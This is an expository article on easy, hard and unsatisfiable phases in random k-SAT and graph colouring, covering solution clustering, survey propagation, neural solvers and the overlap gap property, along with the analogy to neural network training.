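# Easy, hard and impossible phases in random constraint problems, and whether neural network learning has them

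## Random constraint problems and how learning becomes one

In a constraint satisfaction problem, the task is to find values for a set of variables that satisfy every constraint on a list. In school timetabling, for example, the variables are the class times, and no teacher or room can be assigned to two classes at once. In a random constraint satisfaction problem, M constraints on N variables are chosen at random. Physicists and computer scientists study these problems because their difficulty can change abruptly as M grows. When there are few constraints, there are many solutions and simple algorithms find them. With more constraints, many such problems enter a hard phase, where solutions still exist but no known efficient algorithm finds one. With more constraints still, there are no solutions.

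Training a neural network can be written in the same form, with the weights as variables and each training example as a constraint on them. Mézard and Mora (2008) were early proponents of this comparison in *Constraint satisfaction problems and neural networks*. More recently, Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) advocate it in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, where they connect the success of learning algorithms with how solutions are arranged in the space of weights. It is harder to say whether the phases carry over to the networks that people actually train, partly because "adding constraints" means several things in learning.

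### A random formula

The standard example is random 3-SAT. Each of N variables is true or false, and each constraint, called a clause, joins three variables with "or". To generate a clause, one picks three distinct variables at random and negates each with probability one half. Here is a formula with N = 4 and M = 3, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)

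A clause fails for exactly one of the eight settings of its three variables. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ fails only when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true. The remaining variable can be true or false, so each clause rules out 2 of the 16 assignments. No assignment violates two clauses, so 10 solutions remain.

An assignment's energy is the number of clauses it violates. The term comes from physics, where cooling systems settle into low-energy states. Setting all four variables to true violates only the last clause, so that assignment has energy 1. Changing x₄ to false lowers the energy to 0, so the new assignment is a solution.

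To compare two assignments, physicists write true as +1 and false as −1 and compute the overlap

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i s'_i ,$$

where $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the values of variable i in the two assignments. Identical assignments have overlap 1. Two unrelated ones agree on about half the variables, so their overlap is near 0. The two assignments just described agree on three variables and differ on one, which gives (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. Overlaps are the main tool for describing how solutions group together or drift apart, including the clusters they form close to the point where they vanish.

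The constraint density α is the ratio M/N, here 0.75. Theory concerns the limit in which N goes to infinity while α stays fixed, and a statement holds "with high probability" if its probability tends to one in that limit. Large N helps because many quantities then stop depending on which random formula was drawn. Monasson (2007), in *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems*, calls such quantities self-averaging. One example is the smallest fraction of constraints that an assignment can violate.

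Satisfiability also becomes more predictable as N grows. Mézard and Mora plotted the probability that a random 3-SAT formula has a solution for N = 50, 100 and 200. It drops from near one to near zero at about α = 4.3, and the drop is steeper for larger N. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the drop becomes arbitrarily sharp, but his proof left open whether its location might keep shifting with N. In 2026, Carenini and then OpenAI proved that the location settles at a fixed density, the satisfiability threshold, for every clause length from three up, according to Gamarnik (2026) in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, showed that above the threshold, with high probability, every assignment violates at least εN clauses, for some positive ε that depends on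 the density.

### Counting solutions on average

A short calculation puts a ceiling on the threshold. Fix any one assignment. A random clause has a 7/8 chance of being true under it, and the clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all M of them with probability (7/8)^M. There are 2^N assignments. If Z is the number of solutions, its average over random formulas is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = 2^N\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^M = \exp\left\{N\left[\ln 2 - \alpha \ln\tfrac{8}{7}\right]\right\}.$$

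Since Z is a whole number, Markov's inequality implies that the probability that Z is at least 1 cannot exceed its average. Once α passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19, the bracket is negative and the average shrinks to zero exponentially fast, so with high probability there is no solution. This is the first-moment bound.

The true threshold is considerably lower, at about 4.27. At α = 4.5 and N = 1,000, the equation above gives an average of about 10^40 solutions, although almost every formula of that size and density has none. The average is high because a very small share of formulas have an enormous number of solutions.

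Monasson works out the same effect in a toy problem where each constraint requires a single variable to be 0 or 1. A variable is free if equally many constraints require each value, because either choice then violates the same number. If each of the N variables is free with probability ρ, a typical instance has about ρN free variables and so about 2^(ρN) best assignments. The average number of best assignments is (1 + ρ)^N, which is larger for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2 and N = 1,000, the average exceeds the typical number by a factor of more than 10^25. Rare instances with unusually many free variables raise the average, since each additional free variable doubles the count. Solution counts in 3-SAT behave similarly, because a formula that has one solution usually has many variables whose values one can change without violating any constraint.

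Counting only the solutions in which changing any one true variable to false would break a clause gives a tighter bound. Every satisfiable formula has at least one such solution, because we can start from any solution and change true variables to false, one at a time, until every further change would break a clause. Markov's inequality therefore still applies, and the average count is smaller. *On the Satisfiability Threshold and Clustering of Solutions of Random 3-SAT Formulas* (2007) lists a series of bounds from refinements of this kind that fall from 4.758 to 4.506.

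Recent work instead compares the formula with a simpler system of constraints on single variables. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, used this method to prove the bound in the title. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, then lowered the bound to 4.26678, the value physicists had predicted two decades earlier by non-rigorous means. The best lower bounds come from analyses of solution-finding algorithms, which Vorobyev reviews, and these guarantee solutions only up to about 3.52. The 3-SAT threshold is therefore proved to be at most 4.267, but the claim that it equals this value is still a prediction, though one that agrees with simulations.

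### Worst case and typical case

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. This means that if an algorithm could solve every formula in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of N, then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm. For a long time most computer scientists also assumed that the worst 3-SAT formulas require exponential time, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cN) for every c > 0.

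This has no practical effect yet. OpenAI published a separate subexponential algorithm in the same week. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

NP-completeness concerns the worst formula of each size, which chance may almost never produce. Mézard and Mora plot the time a solver needs to find a solution, or to prove that there is none, for random formulas of 50 to 200 variables. The time is short when the density α is well below or well above the threshold, with a high peak in between. NP-completeness does not depend on density, so it cannot explain the peak. It also cannot establish a hard phase, because even a proof that no polynomial algorithm solves every formula would leave open whether one solves almost all random formulas at, say, α = 4.2. Claims about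 hard phases therefore need separate evidence, from the arrangement of solutions or from the failure of particular classes of algorithm.

### Training as a constraint problem

The simplest network that one can treat this way is the perceptron, a single threshold unit. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. A training set consists of M input patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^M$ with labels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_M$, each +1 or −1, and the perceptron classifies all of them correctly if

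$$\sigma_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \xi^a_i > 0 \quad \text{for every } a = 1, \dots, M.$$

During training, the examples are fixed and the weights are the unknowns, so each example acts as a constraint on the weights. For a single unit with three weights, the pattern (+1, −1, +1) with label +1 becomes the condition w₁ − w₂ + w₃ > 0. The energy of a weight vector is the number of training examples it gets wrong, a solution is a weight vector with no training errors, and α is the number of examples per weight. Zecchina and Perrupato extend this to deep networks by replacing the weighted sum with the function the network computes and requiring that function to return the right label on every example.

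The counting argument also applies here. Suppose each weight is +1 or −1 and each label is chosen by a coin toss. Any fixed weight vector then gets each example right with probability 1/2, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−M), and with high probability none exist above α = 1. This bound is again too high, since the actual limit for this binary perceptron is about 0.83.

The correspondence is imperfect. A 3-SAT clause involves three variables, while a perceptron example involves every weight. Most real networks also have continuous weights, which can greatly affect how hard training is. Mézard and Mora point out that efficient algorithms have long existed for training a perceptron with real-valued weights, but the same task is NP-complete when the weights are ±1.

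Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every output sign unchanged, so the error count is flat almost everywhere. Practitioners minimise a smooth loss function instead. If a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm, efficient versions of gradient descent also fail on it, but an "easy" phase means only that some efficient algorithm works, and that algorithm may be very different from gradient descent. Finding any solution is enough in satisfiability, but in learning some solutions predict new data much better than others.

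### Three versions of the analogy

Discussions of phases in learning often run together three set-ups in which the words "easy", "hard" and "impossible" mean different things.

The learning problem most like 3-SAT is fitting random labels. A coin toss decides each label, so there is no rule to discover and the network can only store the examples. Zecchina and Perrupato call this the storage setting. Each new example can only remove weight vectors from the set of solutions, so more data make the task harder. At some density, called the capacity, no solutions remain. "Impossible" here means that the constraints contradict one another.

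In another version of the problem, a hidden network, the teacher, labels the examples, and a second network of the same design, the student, trains on them. The teacher's weights satisfy every constraint however many examples there are, so the constraints never contradict each other. The aim is now to recover those weights. At low α this is impossible because too many weight vectors fit the examples, and no amount of computation can tell which of them produced the labels. For the binary perceptron, Zecchina and Perrupato give a threshold density of about 1.25, below which exponentially many weight vectors fit and above which only the teacher's weights do. More data help, so the phases come in the reverse order. Recovery is impossible at first. It may then be hard, meaning that the data determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. With enough examples it becomes easy.

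Two kinds of impossibility are easy to confuse in the binary perceptron with exactly one example per weight. Random labels are impossible to fit because no weight vector satisfies them all, while a teacher is impossible to recover exactly because exponentially many weight vectors fit its labels. Adding enough examples would make the teacher recoverable, but it would also add to the constraints that already make random labels impossible to fit.

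Practitioners more often keep the data fixed and enlarge the network. Widening the network raises N, which lowers α and makes fitting easier. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and trainable binary weights in the second, which has to reproduce the labels of a simpler teacher. When the network is narrow, it cannot fit the data. Beyond a certain width solutions exist, but Zecchina and Perrupato conjecture that algorithms cannot reach them efficiently. The algorithms they discuss succeed only at a greater width. "Impossible" here means that the network has too few weights for its data. Outright failure to fit can return even with a teacher, because the student has a different design and generally has no setting of its weights that copies the teacher exactly.

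Widening a network also does more than lower α. Adding variables to a 3-SAT formula without changing its clauses leaves the old constraints as they were and the new variables unconstrained. In a network, however, a new weight enters the condition for every training example, so widening changes all of these conditions.

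## Random 3-SAT: how the solutions break up as clauses are added

In the 1990s, researchers found that solving time peaks near the satisfiability threshold and varies enormously there from one formula to the next. Just below the threshold, a typical formula still has exponentially many solutions, so the threshold alone does not explain why finding one is hard. Physicists looked for the explanation in how those solutions are arranged.

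### From one cluster to none

Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in a single variable. At low density, chains of neighbours connect almost all the solutions into one cluster. Each added clause removes solutions, which eventually breaks the chains. In *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008) calculated the density at which this happens for clauses of k variables, using the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. The method calculates how variables would behave if one of their clauses were missing, and requires the results to agree across the whole formula. It is not rigorous for short clauses, although mathematicians have proved most of the resulting picture for long ones.

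The stages are clearest in 4-SAT, where each clause has four variables. At a density of 9.38, the clustering threshold, the solutions split into exponentially many clusters, each with an exponentially small share of the total. Moving from one cluster to another requires changing a number of variables proportional to N. At 9.547, the condensation threshold, there are still exponentially many clusters, but most solutions now lie in a few of the largest, whose number stays bounded as N grows. Above this density, the value of one variable in a typical solution depends on variables far away in the formula.

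The next change is that variables freeze inside the clusters. A frozen variable takes the same value in every solution of its cluster, and smaller clusters are more likely to contain frozen variables. *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems* (Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2015) distinguishes two thresholds. Most solutions lie in clusters with frozen variables after the rigidity threshold, and all solutions do after the freezing threshold. The satisfiability threshold comes last. Clusters still contain many solutions just before it, so formulas lose their solutions because whole clusters vanish rather than shrink to nothing.

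| Threshold | What happens there | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Solutions split into separate clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| Condensation | A few clusters hold most solutions | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| Rigidity | Typical solutions have frozen variables | 4.2635 | 9.883 |
| Freezing | All solutions have frozen variables | uncertain | unknown |
| Satisfiability | No solutions remain | 4.267 | 9.931 |

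In 3-SAT the first two thresholds coincide. Montanari and colleagues measured how strongly one variable depends on all the variables at a given distance from it. In 4-SAT the long-distance part of this dependence jumps from zero to a positive value at a density of 9.38. In 3-SAT it grows smoothly from zero at 3.86, and at no density do exponentially many clusters share the solutions evenly. A single level of clusters may also be too simple a description of 3-SAT, because for some settings the equations behind it have only inconsistent solutions. The order of the later thresholds also depends on k. In 6-SAT typical solutions freeze at 39.87, before condensation at 43.08.

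### Complexity and the two clustering values

The complexity Σ is the logarithm of the number of clusters, divided by N. Since clusters differ in size, it helps to count them size by size. Suppose that $e^{N\Sigma(s)}$ clusters contain about $e^{Ns}$ solutions each. Together they contain

$$e^{N\Sigma(s)} \times e^{Ns} = e^{N[\Sigma(s)+s]}$$

solutions. For large N, the size with the largest exponent outweighs all others, so a solution picked at random almost surely lies in a cluster for which Σ(s) + s is greatest. If Σ is positive at that size, exponentially many clusters share the solutions. As clauses accumulate, Σ at that size falls, and condensation occurs when it reaches zero. Beyond that density, the sizes that would have the largest exponent no longer occur, and the few largest clusters that do exist dominate.

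A cluster picked at random almost surely has the size that maximises Σ(s) alone, since big clusters count no more than small ones. Sources disagree about where 3-SAT clusters because some weight all clusters equally and others weight each by its number of solutions. Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina made the first full calculation in 2002 using equal weights, and found that clusters first appear at 3.921. Montanari and colleagues weighted clusters by their number of solutions and obtained 3.86. They argue that theirs is the right criterion, because clustering concerns what happens to most solutions. The earlier method also detects clusters only through their frozen variables, so it misses clusters that form without any. In 4-SAT the two values are much further apart and in the opposite order. Equal weighting finds clusters from 8.297, but until 9.38 they contain a negligible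 share of the solutions. Both calculations give the same satisfiability threshold, where the complexity reaches zero and no clusters of any size remain.

The 2002 theory also describes where greedy searches get stuck. A greedy search changes a variable only if the change does not increase the number of violated clauses. It can get stuck in a group of assignments that all violate the same number of clauses, where no small set of changes lowers that number. According to the theory, there are exponentially many of these groups above 3.92 clauses per variable, and the most numerous all have about the same energy per variable, called the threshold energy. If their complexity exceeds that of the solution clusters by 0.01, they outnumber the solution clusters by a factor of about 10^43 at N = 10,000. Greedy searches usually end up in them, with a small but positive fraction of clauses violated.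 Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina therefore called the range from 3.92 to 4.267 the hard satisfiable phase.

### Warnings and surveys on a small formula

The same theory produced a solver, survey propagation, which estimates how each variable behaves across the clusters. The following formula is small enough to check by hand:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₅ ∨ ¬x₆) ∧ (¬x₅ ∨ x₆) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₇) ∧ (x₅ ∨ ¬x₇)

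Most of its clauses have two variables, as often happens in 3-SAT once a solver has fixed some of the others. The first six clauses force x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆. Switching a pair from true to false takes two changes, with a violated clause in between, so solutions with different settings of the pairs belong to different clusters. (In a large random formula the gap between clusters would be proportional to N.)

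The second-to-last clause requires x₇ to be true if x₁ and x₃ are both false, and the last clause requires x₇ to be false if x₅ is false. These requirements conflict when x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all false, which rules out one of the eight settings of the pairs and leaves seven clusters. x₇ must be true in one cluster, must be false in three, and can take either value in the other three.

Warning propagation reconstructs a single cluster by passing yes-or-no messages. A warning from a clause to a variable means that the clause needs this variable to satisfy it. Consider the cluster where the first two pairs are false and the third is true:

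1. Since x₂ is false, only a false x₁ can satisfy (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), so this clause sends x₁ the warning "false". In the same way, x₃ receives the warning "false" from (¬x₃ ∨ x₄).
2. Both of the other variables in A now have warnings towards values that fail A, so A sends x₇ the warning "true".
3. The third pair is true, which satisfies B, so B sends x₇ nothing.
4. With one warning and nothing against it, x₇ becomes true.

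On a large formula, warning propagation starts from arbitrary warnings and updates them until they stop changing. At low density, only one set of warnings is consistent. Once clusters with frozen variables appear, each cluster has its own consistent set, and warning propagation cannot combine them.

Survey propagation replaces each yes-or-no warning with the fraction of clusters in which the clause sends it. Without A, x₁ is false in half of the clusters and so is x₃, so A warns x₇ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. B warns x₇ whenever x₅ is false, which has probability 1/2. The probability that only A warns x₇ is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, the probability that only B does is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the probability that neither does is also 3/8. In the remaining 1/8, both warn x₇ and the warnings contradict each other, so the algorithm discards this case. Dividing the other three probabilities by their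 total, 7/8, gives 1/7 for true, 3/7 for false and 3/7 for free. These are exactly the proportions in the list of clusters.

In general, if η is the probability of a warning from clause a to variable i, the update is

$$\eta_{a\to i} = \prod_{j \in a,\, j\neq i} \frac{\pi_j^-\,(1-\pi_j^+)}{1-\pi_j^+\pi_j^-}.$$

Here $\pi_j^-$ is the probability that at least one other clause pushes variable j towards the value that does not satisfy clause a, and $\pi_j^+$ is the probability that at least one pushes it the other way. Each equals one minus the product of (1 − η) over the other clauses that could push j that way. The product over j treats the variables of a clause as independent once that clause is removed. This is nearly right in a large random formula, because the variables are then usually far apart.

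Belief propagation, an older algorithm, has the same structure as survey propagation but counts solutions instead of clusters. In the small formula, x₇ is true in four of the ten solutions, so exact belief propagation would give it a 40% probability of being true. That percentage does not show that x₇ is free in three of the seven clusters.

A procedure called decimation turns the surveys into a solution. It fixes the variable whose preferred value eliminates the fewest clusters, simplifies the formula and computes the surveys again. Here it first sets x₇ to false, which keeps six of the seven clusters, while the best choice for any other variable keeps only four. With x₇ false, B is satisfied and A shrinks to (x₁ ∨ x₃). Setting x₁ to true satisfies A and forces x₂ to be true. The remaining two pairs can then take either value.

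In a large formula, decimation continues until all the surveys are zero. The remaining formula is usually easy to solve, and the algorithm passes it to a local search called WalkSAT. WalkSAT repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables, sometimes choosing the variable at random and sometimes choosing the one that breaks the fewest other clauses.

### What the solvers reached

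In 2002, survey propagation with decimation solved every hard 3-SAT benchmark then published, with N = 2,000. Zecchina and Perrupato report that it also solved random formulas with N = 100,000 at densities up to about 4.2, well inside the region that the theory had just predicted would be hard. *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability* (Parisi, 2003) put the limiting density at about 4.252 for N = 1,000,000, with a running time roughly proportional to N.

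Decimation never revises a choice, even when a value that looked safe early on, with most variables still open, later conflicts with its neighbours. Parisi's remedy was to let the algorithm release variables it had already fixed, and Marino and colleagues tested this systematically. After each round of surveys, their version either fixes the variables with the strongest preferences or releases those whose current value has lost most of its support. With nine releases for every ten assignments, it takes about ten times as long as plain decimation, but the time still grows almost linearly with N.

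They estimated where the algorithm fails by tracking the complexity that remains when decimation reaches the easy part of the formula. This remaining complexity falls almost linearly as density rises, and runs fail when it reaches zero. In 4-SAT, it reaches zero at about 9.83 without backtracking and 9.9 with it, which leaves a small gap below the satisfiability threshold of 9.931. In 3-SAT, backtracking moves the limit from 4.2525 to an extrapolated 4.268. That is just above the predicted satisfiability threshold of 4.267, so the extrapolation is probably a little too high. Even so, it suggests that random 3-SAT, the textbook example, has almost no hard phase.

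*Minimizing energy below the glass thresholds* (2004) applied survey propagation above the satisfiability threshold, where the aim is to violate as few clauses as possible. Even a basic version of the algorithm needed some backtracking there, although it could work without it below the threshold.

These results overturned the first theory of hardness. Its mathematics still holds, but it treated sampling solutions uniformly and finding one solution as the same task. Uniform sampling is hard above the clustering threshold, because an algorithm must visit every cluster in proportion to its size, and moving between clusters means passing through many assignments that violate clauses. Finding one solution requires reaching only one cluster, which may be an unusual one. Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*,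 recount how researchers first proposed clustering as the limit of local search, and then condensation, because belief propagation gives correct probabilities up to that point. Local search algorithms have since found solutions beyond both thresholds.

One of them is simulated annealing, which does not use the cavity equations. It starts from a random assignment and proposes to flip one variable at a time. It accepts every flip that does not increase the energy, and accepts a flip that increases it by ΔE with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$. The temperature T starts high, so that the search can escape local minima, and gradually falls to zero. If T fell slowly enough to keep the search in equilibrium, it would end up sampling uniformly from the solutions, but clustering would make this take exponentially long. Real runs are much shorter and fall out of equilibrium, so thresholds calculated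 for typical solutions need not apply to them. Angelini and colleagues found that annealing can solve instances beyond the clustering threshold and, for small k, beyond the condensation threshold as well.

They also found that the algorithm's limit depends on its running time. They let the running time grow as N² or N³ and looked for the density at which the success curves for different N cross. Below that density, success becomes more likely as N grows, and above it less likely. The crossing point is different for N² and N³, so an algorithm may have several thresholds, one for each power of N. When a linear-time method finds a problem "hard", it may only have stopped too early.

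Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured this dependence directly in a related problem, colouring the nodes of a random graph with five colours so that no linked nodes match. Their solver, focused Metropolis search, has an acceptance rule similar to annealing's, but only tries changing variables in violated constraints. They ran it without a time limit on 10,000 graphs at each of three densities, all guaranteed to have a colouring. With an average of 12.5 links per node, the typical number of sweeps through the graph levels off as N grows. At 13.0, beyond the clustering threshold of 12.84, it grows roughly in proportion to N. At 13.5 it grows faster than any power of N, although colourings exist up to 13.67. On this evidence, colouring has a hard phase, at least for this solver, but it starts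 at a density well above the clustering threshold.

### Frozen clusters as the obstacle

Frozen clusters may stop a search even if clusters alone do not. The conjecture is that finding a solution in a frozen cluster takes exponential time, so efficient algorithms succeed only while unfrozen clusters exist. The idea goes back to 1999, when Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues linked hardness to a "backbone" of variables that can take only one value.

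The argument depends on how many variables an algorithm must set correctly at once. Other researchers have proved that the frozen fraction of a cluster is either zero or at least $(\alpha e^2)^{-1/(k-2)}$. For 3-SAT at α = 4.26, this minimum is about 3%, or some 32,000 variables when N is a million. An algorithm that set each of these correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would get them all right with probability below 10^−138. The argument's weak point is the assumption of independence, because an algorithm might exploit the correlations that freeze the variables.

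To test the conjecture, Marino and colleagues checked their 3-SAT solutions at N = 1,000,000 for frozen variables with a procedure called whitening. Whitening marks a variable as free if every clause containing it is either satisfied by another variable or contains a variable already marked free. It repeats this until it can mark no more variables, and any left unmarked are frozen. In all the solutions they found, whitening marked every variable as free.

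This fits the conjecture, but 3-SAT leaves little room for a strict test because typical solutions freeze only at 4.2635 and solutions run out at 4.267. The freezing threshold is also poorly known. An exhaustive search of formulas with at most 100 variables placed it at 4.254, which must be too low, since the backtracking solver found unfrozen solutions beyond that density. In 4-SAT, the solver's extrapolated limit of 9.9 lies just above the rigidity threshold of 9.883, where unfrozen solutions have become a small minority. If the conjecture holds, a good algorithm should fail at roughly this density. But at the sizes tested the solver found no solutions above 9.883, and nobody knows where the last unfrozen 4-SAT solutions disappear. Survey propagation may also favour unfrozen solutions for reasons specific to that method, in which case its successes are only weak evidence about other methods.

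The conjecture fails when each clause is a linear equation modulo two. The solutions form frozen clusters at high density, but Gaussian elimination still solves the equations quickly. So freezing can at most block algorithms that do not exploit such special structure. Zecchina and Perrupato regard the existence of unfrozen clusters as necessary but not sufficient for efficient search in problems like k-SAT.

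Angelini and colleagues discuss an alternative based on the paths a search takes. Above the clustering threshold there may still be "canyons", regions that lead down to zero energy and attract searches from many different starting points. On this view the hard phase begins when the canyons disappear, which would happen no later than freezing. Researchers have checked this idea for simulated annealing in certain magnet models, but it has not produced a proof of hardness for k-SAT. Proofs of hardness have come from the overlap gap property, which concerns distances between solutions instead of frozen variables.

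### Graph neural networks as solvers

Physicists derived the update rules of survey propagation by hand, but a graph neural network can learn such rules from examples. In NeuroSAT, for instance, every clause, variable and negated variable has a list of numbers. In each round, learned functions update the numbers of each clause from those of its variables, and then the reverse. After the last round, another learned function converts the numbers into an assignment. A newer network, QuerySAT, also tries assignments along the way and uses the clauses they violate to improve the next attempt.

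Skenderi and colleagues compared both networks with classical solvers on random formulas, at densities from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. They trained the networks on 168,000 3-SAT and 84,000 4-SAT formulas with 16 to 256 variables, and tested them on new formulas of the same sizes and on larger ones with 512 and 1,024 variables. The number of rounds grew with N, because a fixed small number worked much worse on large formulas. The comparison uses the version of NeuroSAT trained to reduce violated clauses, because it worked far better than the version trained to copy known solutions.

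Each solver's score below is the percentage of formulas it solved, out of those that at least one solver solved. Its limit is the density beyond which it fails on large formulas, estimated roughly from its success curves at different formula sizes.

| Solver | 3-SAT, N ≤ 256 | 3-SAT, N = 512 and 1,024 | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT, N ≤ 256 | 4-SAT, N = 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
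| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 71.1 | 3.8 | 47.5 | 15.3 | at most 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 89.6 | 4.1 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 4.1 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | over 99.9 | 99.8 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 9.8 |

Survey propagation with decimation, without backtracking, reached density limits of 4.2 on 3-SAT and 9.7 on 4-SAT. QuerySAT comes close to the classical methods on 3-SAT, the easier case and the one that earlier studies of neural solvers mostly tested. The gap is much wider on 4-SAT, even at sizes used in training, so unfamiliar sizes cannot be the whole explanation. QuerySAT fails on 4-SAT at density 9.1, below the clustering threshold of 9.38, so the splitting of typical solutions into clusters cannot be what stops it. It was also slower on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables at density 4.1, taking an average of 134 seconds per formula,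 compared with 1.8 for focused Metropolis search. The comparison covers only two network designs for satisfiability, and a larger network or one trained on larger formulas might do better.

These results concern networks used as solvers, not training treated as a constraint problem. When NeuroSAT runs on a formula, the unknowns are the formula's true-or-false variables. The weights, which were the unknowns during training, stay fixed. A network can therefore fail on 4-SAT even if its training went smoothly, for example because no setting of its weights gives a good general solver.

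One network in the benchmark comes closer to combining the two roles. Skenderi and colleagues tested it on graph colouring, training it from scratch on each graph. Gradient descent does the searching by adjusting the network's weights until its output is a valid colouring. With five colours, this method failed beyond about 11.4 links per node at most, compared with 13.0 for focused Metropolis search. But the constraints are still the links of a single graph, and the trained weights have no further use once that graph is coloured.

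## Random k-SAT with long clauses: a proven barrier for stable algorithms

For clauses of three or four variables, the best solvers come close to the satisfiability threshold. With long clauses, solutions exist across a wide range of densities where no known efficient algorithm finds them. For large enough k, mathematicians have used the overlap gap property to prove that classes of algorithms fail in most of that range.

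### Where solutions end and algorithms stop

The first-moment bound extends to k-SAT. The average number of solutions is 2^N(1 − 2^−k)^M, which shrinks to zero once the density passes about 2^k ln 2. For long clauses this bound is almost exact. The true threshold is about 0.85 lower, up to a correction that vanishes as k grows. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved the threshold's exact location for large k in 2015.

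The best algorithm with a proven guarantee is Fix, which Amin Coja-Oghlan published in 2010. It finds a satisfying assignment with high probability up to a density of about 2^k ln k / k. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) still treats Fix as the reference point, and notes that proving at which densities solutions exist does not show how to find them.

| Clauses per variable | k = 10 | k = 20 |
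|---|---|---|
| Solutions exist up to about 2^k ln 2 | 710 | 727,000 |
| Fix succeeds up to about 2^k ln k / k | 236 | 157,000 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The ratio keeps growing with k. However, both formulas are asymptotic, and the second can be far from what algorithms achieve when clauses are short. At k = 4 it gives 5.5, but survey propagation with backtracking reaches about 9.9.

For large k, Fix's limit is also the density at which typical solutions split into clusters and almost all their variables freeze. This suggests a barrier but does not prove one. The first proofs mostly dealt with one algorithm at a time. Hetterich showed in 2016 that survey propagation with decimation, which is very successful on short clauses, fails above 2^k ln k / k when k is large. Coja-Oghlan, Haqshenas and Hetterich showed that WalkSAT fails above a constant multiple of 2^k (ln k)² / k.

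### The overlap gap property

Two assignments that differ on a fraction x of the variables have overlap 1 − 2x. A formula has the overlap gap property if, for some x₁ < x₂, no two of its solutions differ on a fraction between x₁ and x₂. Any two solutions are then either close together or far apart.

One can locate such a gap by counting pairs of solutions. Each assignment violates a random clause with probability 2^−k. Both violate it with probability 2^−k(1 − x)^k, because they must agree on all k of its variables to do so. The average number of pairs of solutions at distance x is therefore approximately

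$$\exp\left\{N\left[\ln 2 + H(x) - \frac{\alpha}{2^k}\left(2-(1-x)^k\right)\right]\right\},$$

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) accounts for the choice of variables on which the two differ.

For k = 20 and a density of 654,000, which is 90% of 2^k ln 2, the bracket is negative when x lies between about 0.012 and 0.24. So with high probability, no two solutions differ on between about 1.2% and 24% of the variables, which means that no two have an overlap between about 0.52 and 0.976. Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi, and separately Mézard, Mora and Zecchina, first used such gaps around 2005 to prove that solutions form clusters when k is at least 8.

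The argument against algorithms needs the same property to hold across a family of related formulas. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, calls this the ensemble version. For any two formulas in the family, any solution of one and any solution of the other must differ on either at most a fraction x₁ of the variables or at least a fraction x₂. If the two formulas are independent, the solutions must differ on at least a fraction x₂.

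The calculation above also covers this case. When two assignments face the same clause, their failures can coincide, which makes it slightly more likely that neither fails. Failures coincide less often when the clauses differ, so replacing shared clauses with different ones only lowers the average number of pairs. For independent formulas, the term (1 − x)^k effectively disappears, and the bracket is negative from x = 0 to about 0.24.

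### Why a stable algorithm cannot cross the gap

A stable algorithm is one whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. The proof that such algorithms fail is a continuity argument, shown here with the numbers from the example:

1. Start with a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time with fresh random ones. After M replacements, the formula is independent of the first.
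2. Run the algorithm on every formula along the way, and suppose that it solves them all.
3. Compare each output with the first one. The distance starts at 0. It ends at 24% or more, because solutions of independent formulas are never closer than that.
4. The distance can never lie between 1.2% and 24%, so at some step it must jump across this range.
5. At that step, one new clause changes the algorithm's output on at least 22.8% of the variables. A stable algorithm cannot do this, so it must have failed on at least one of the formulas.

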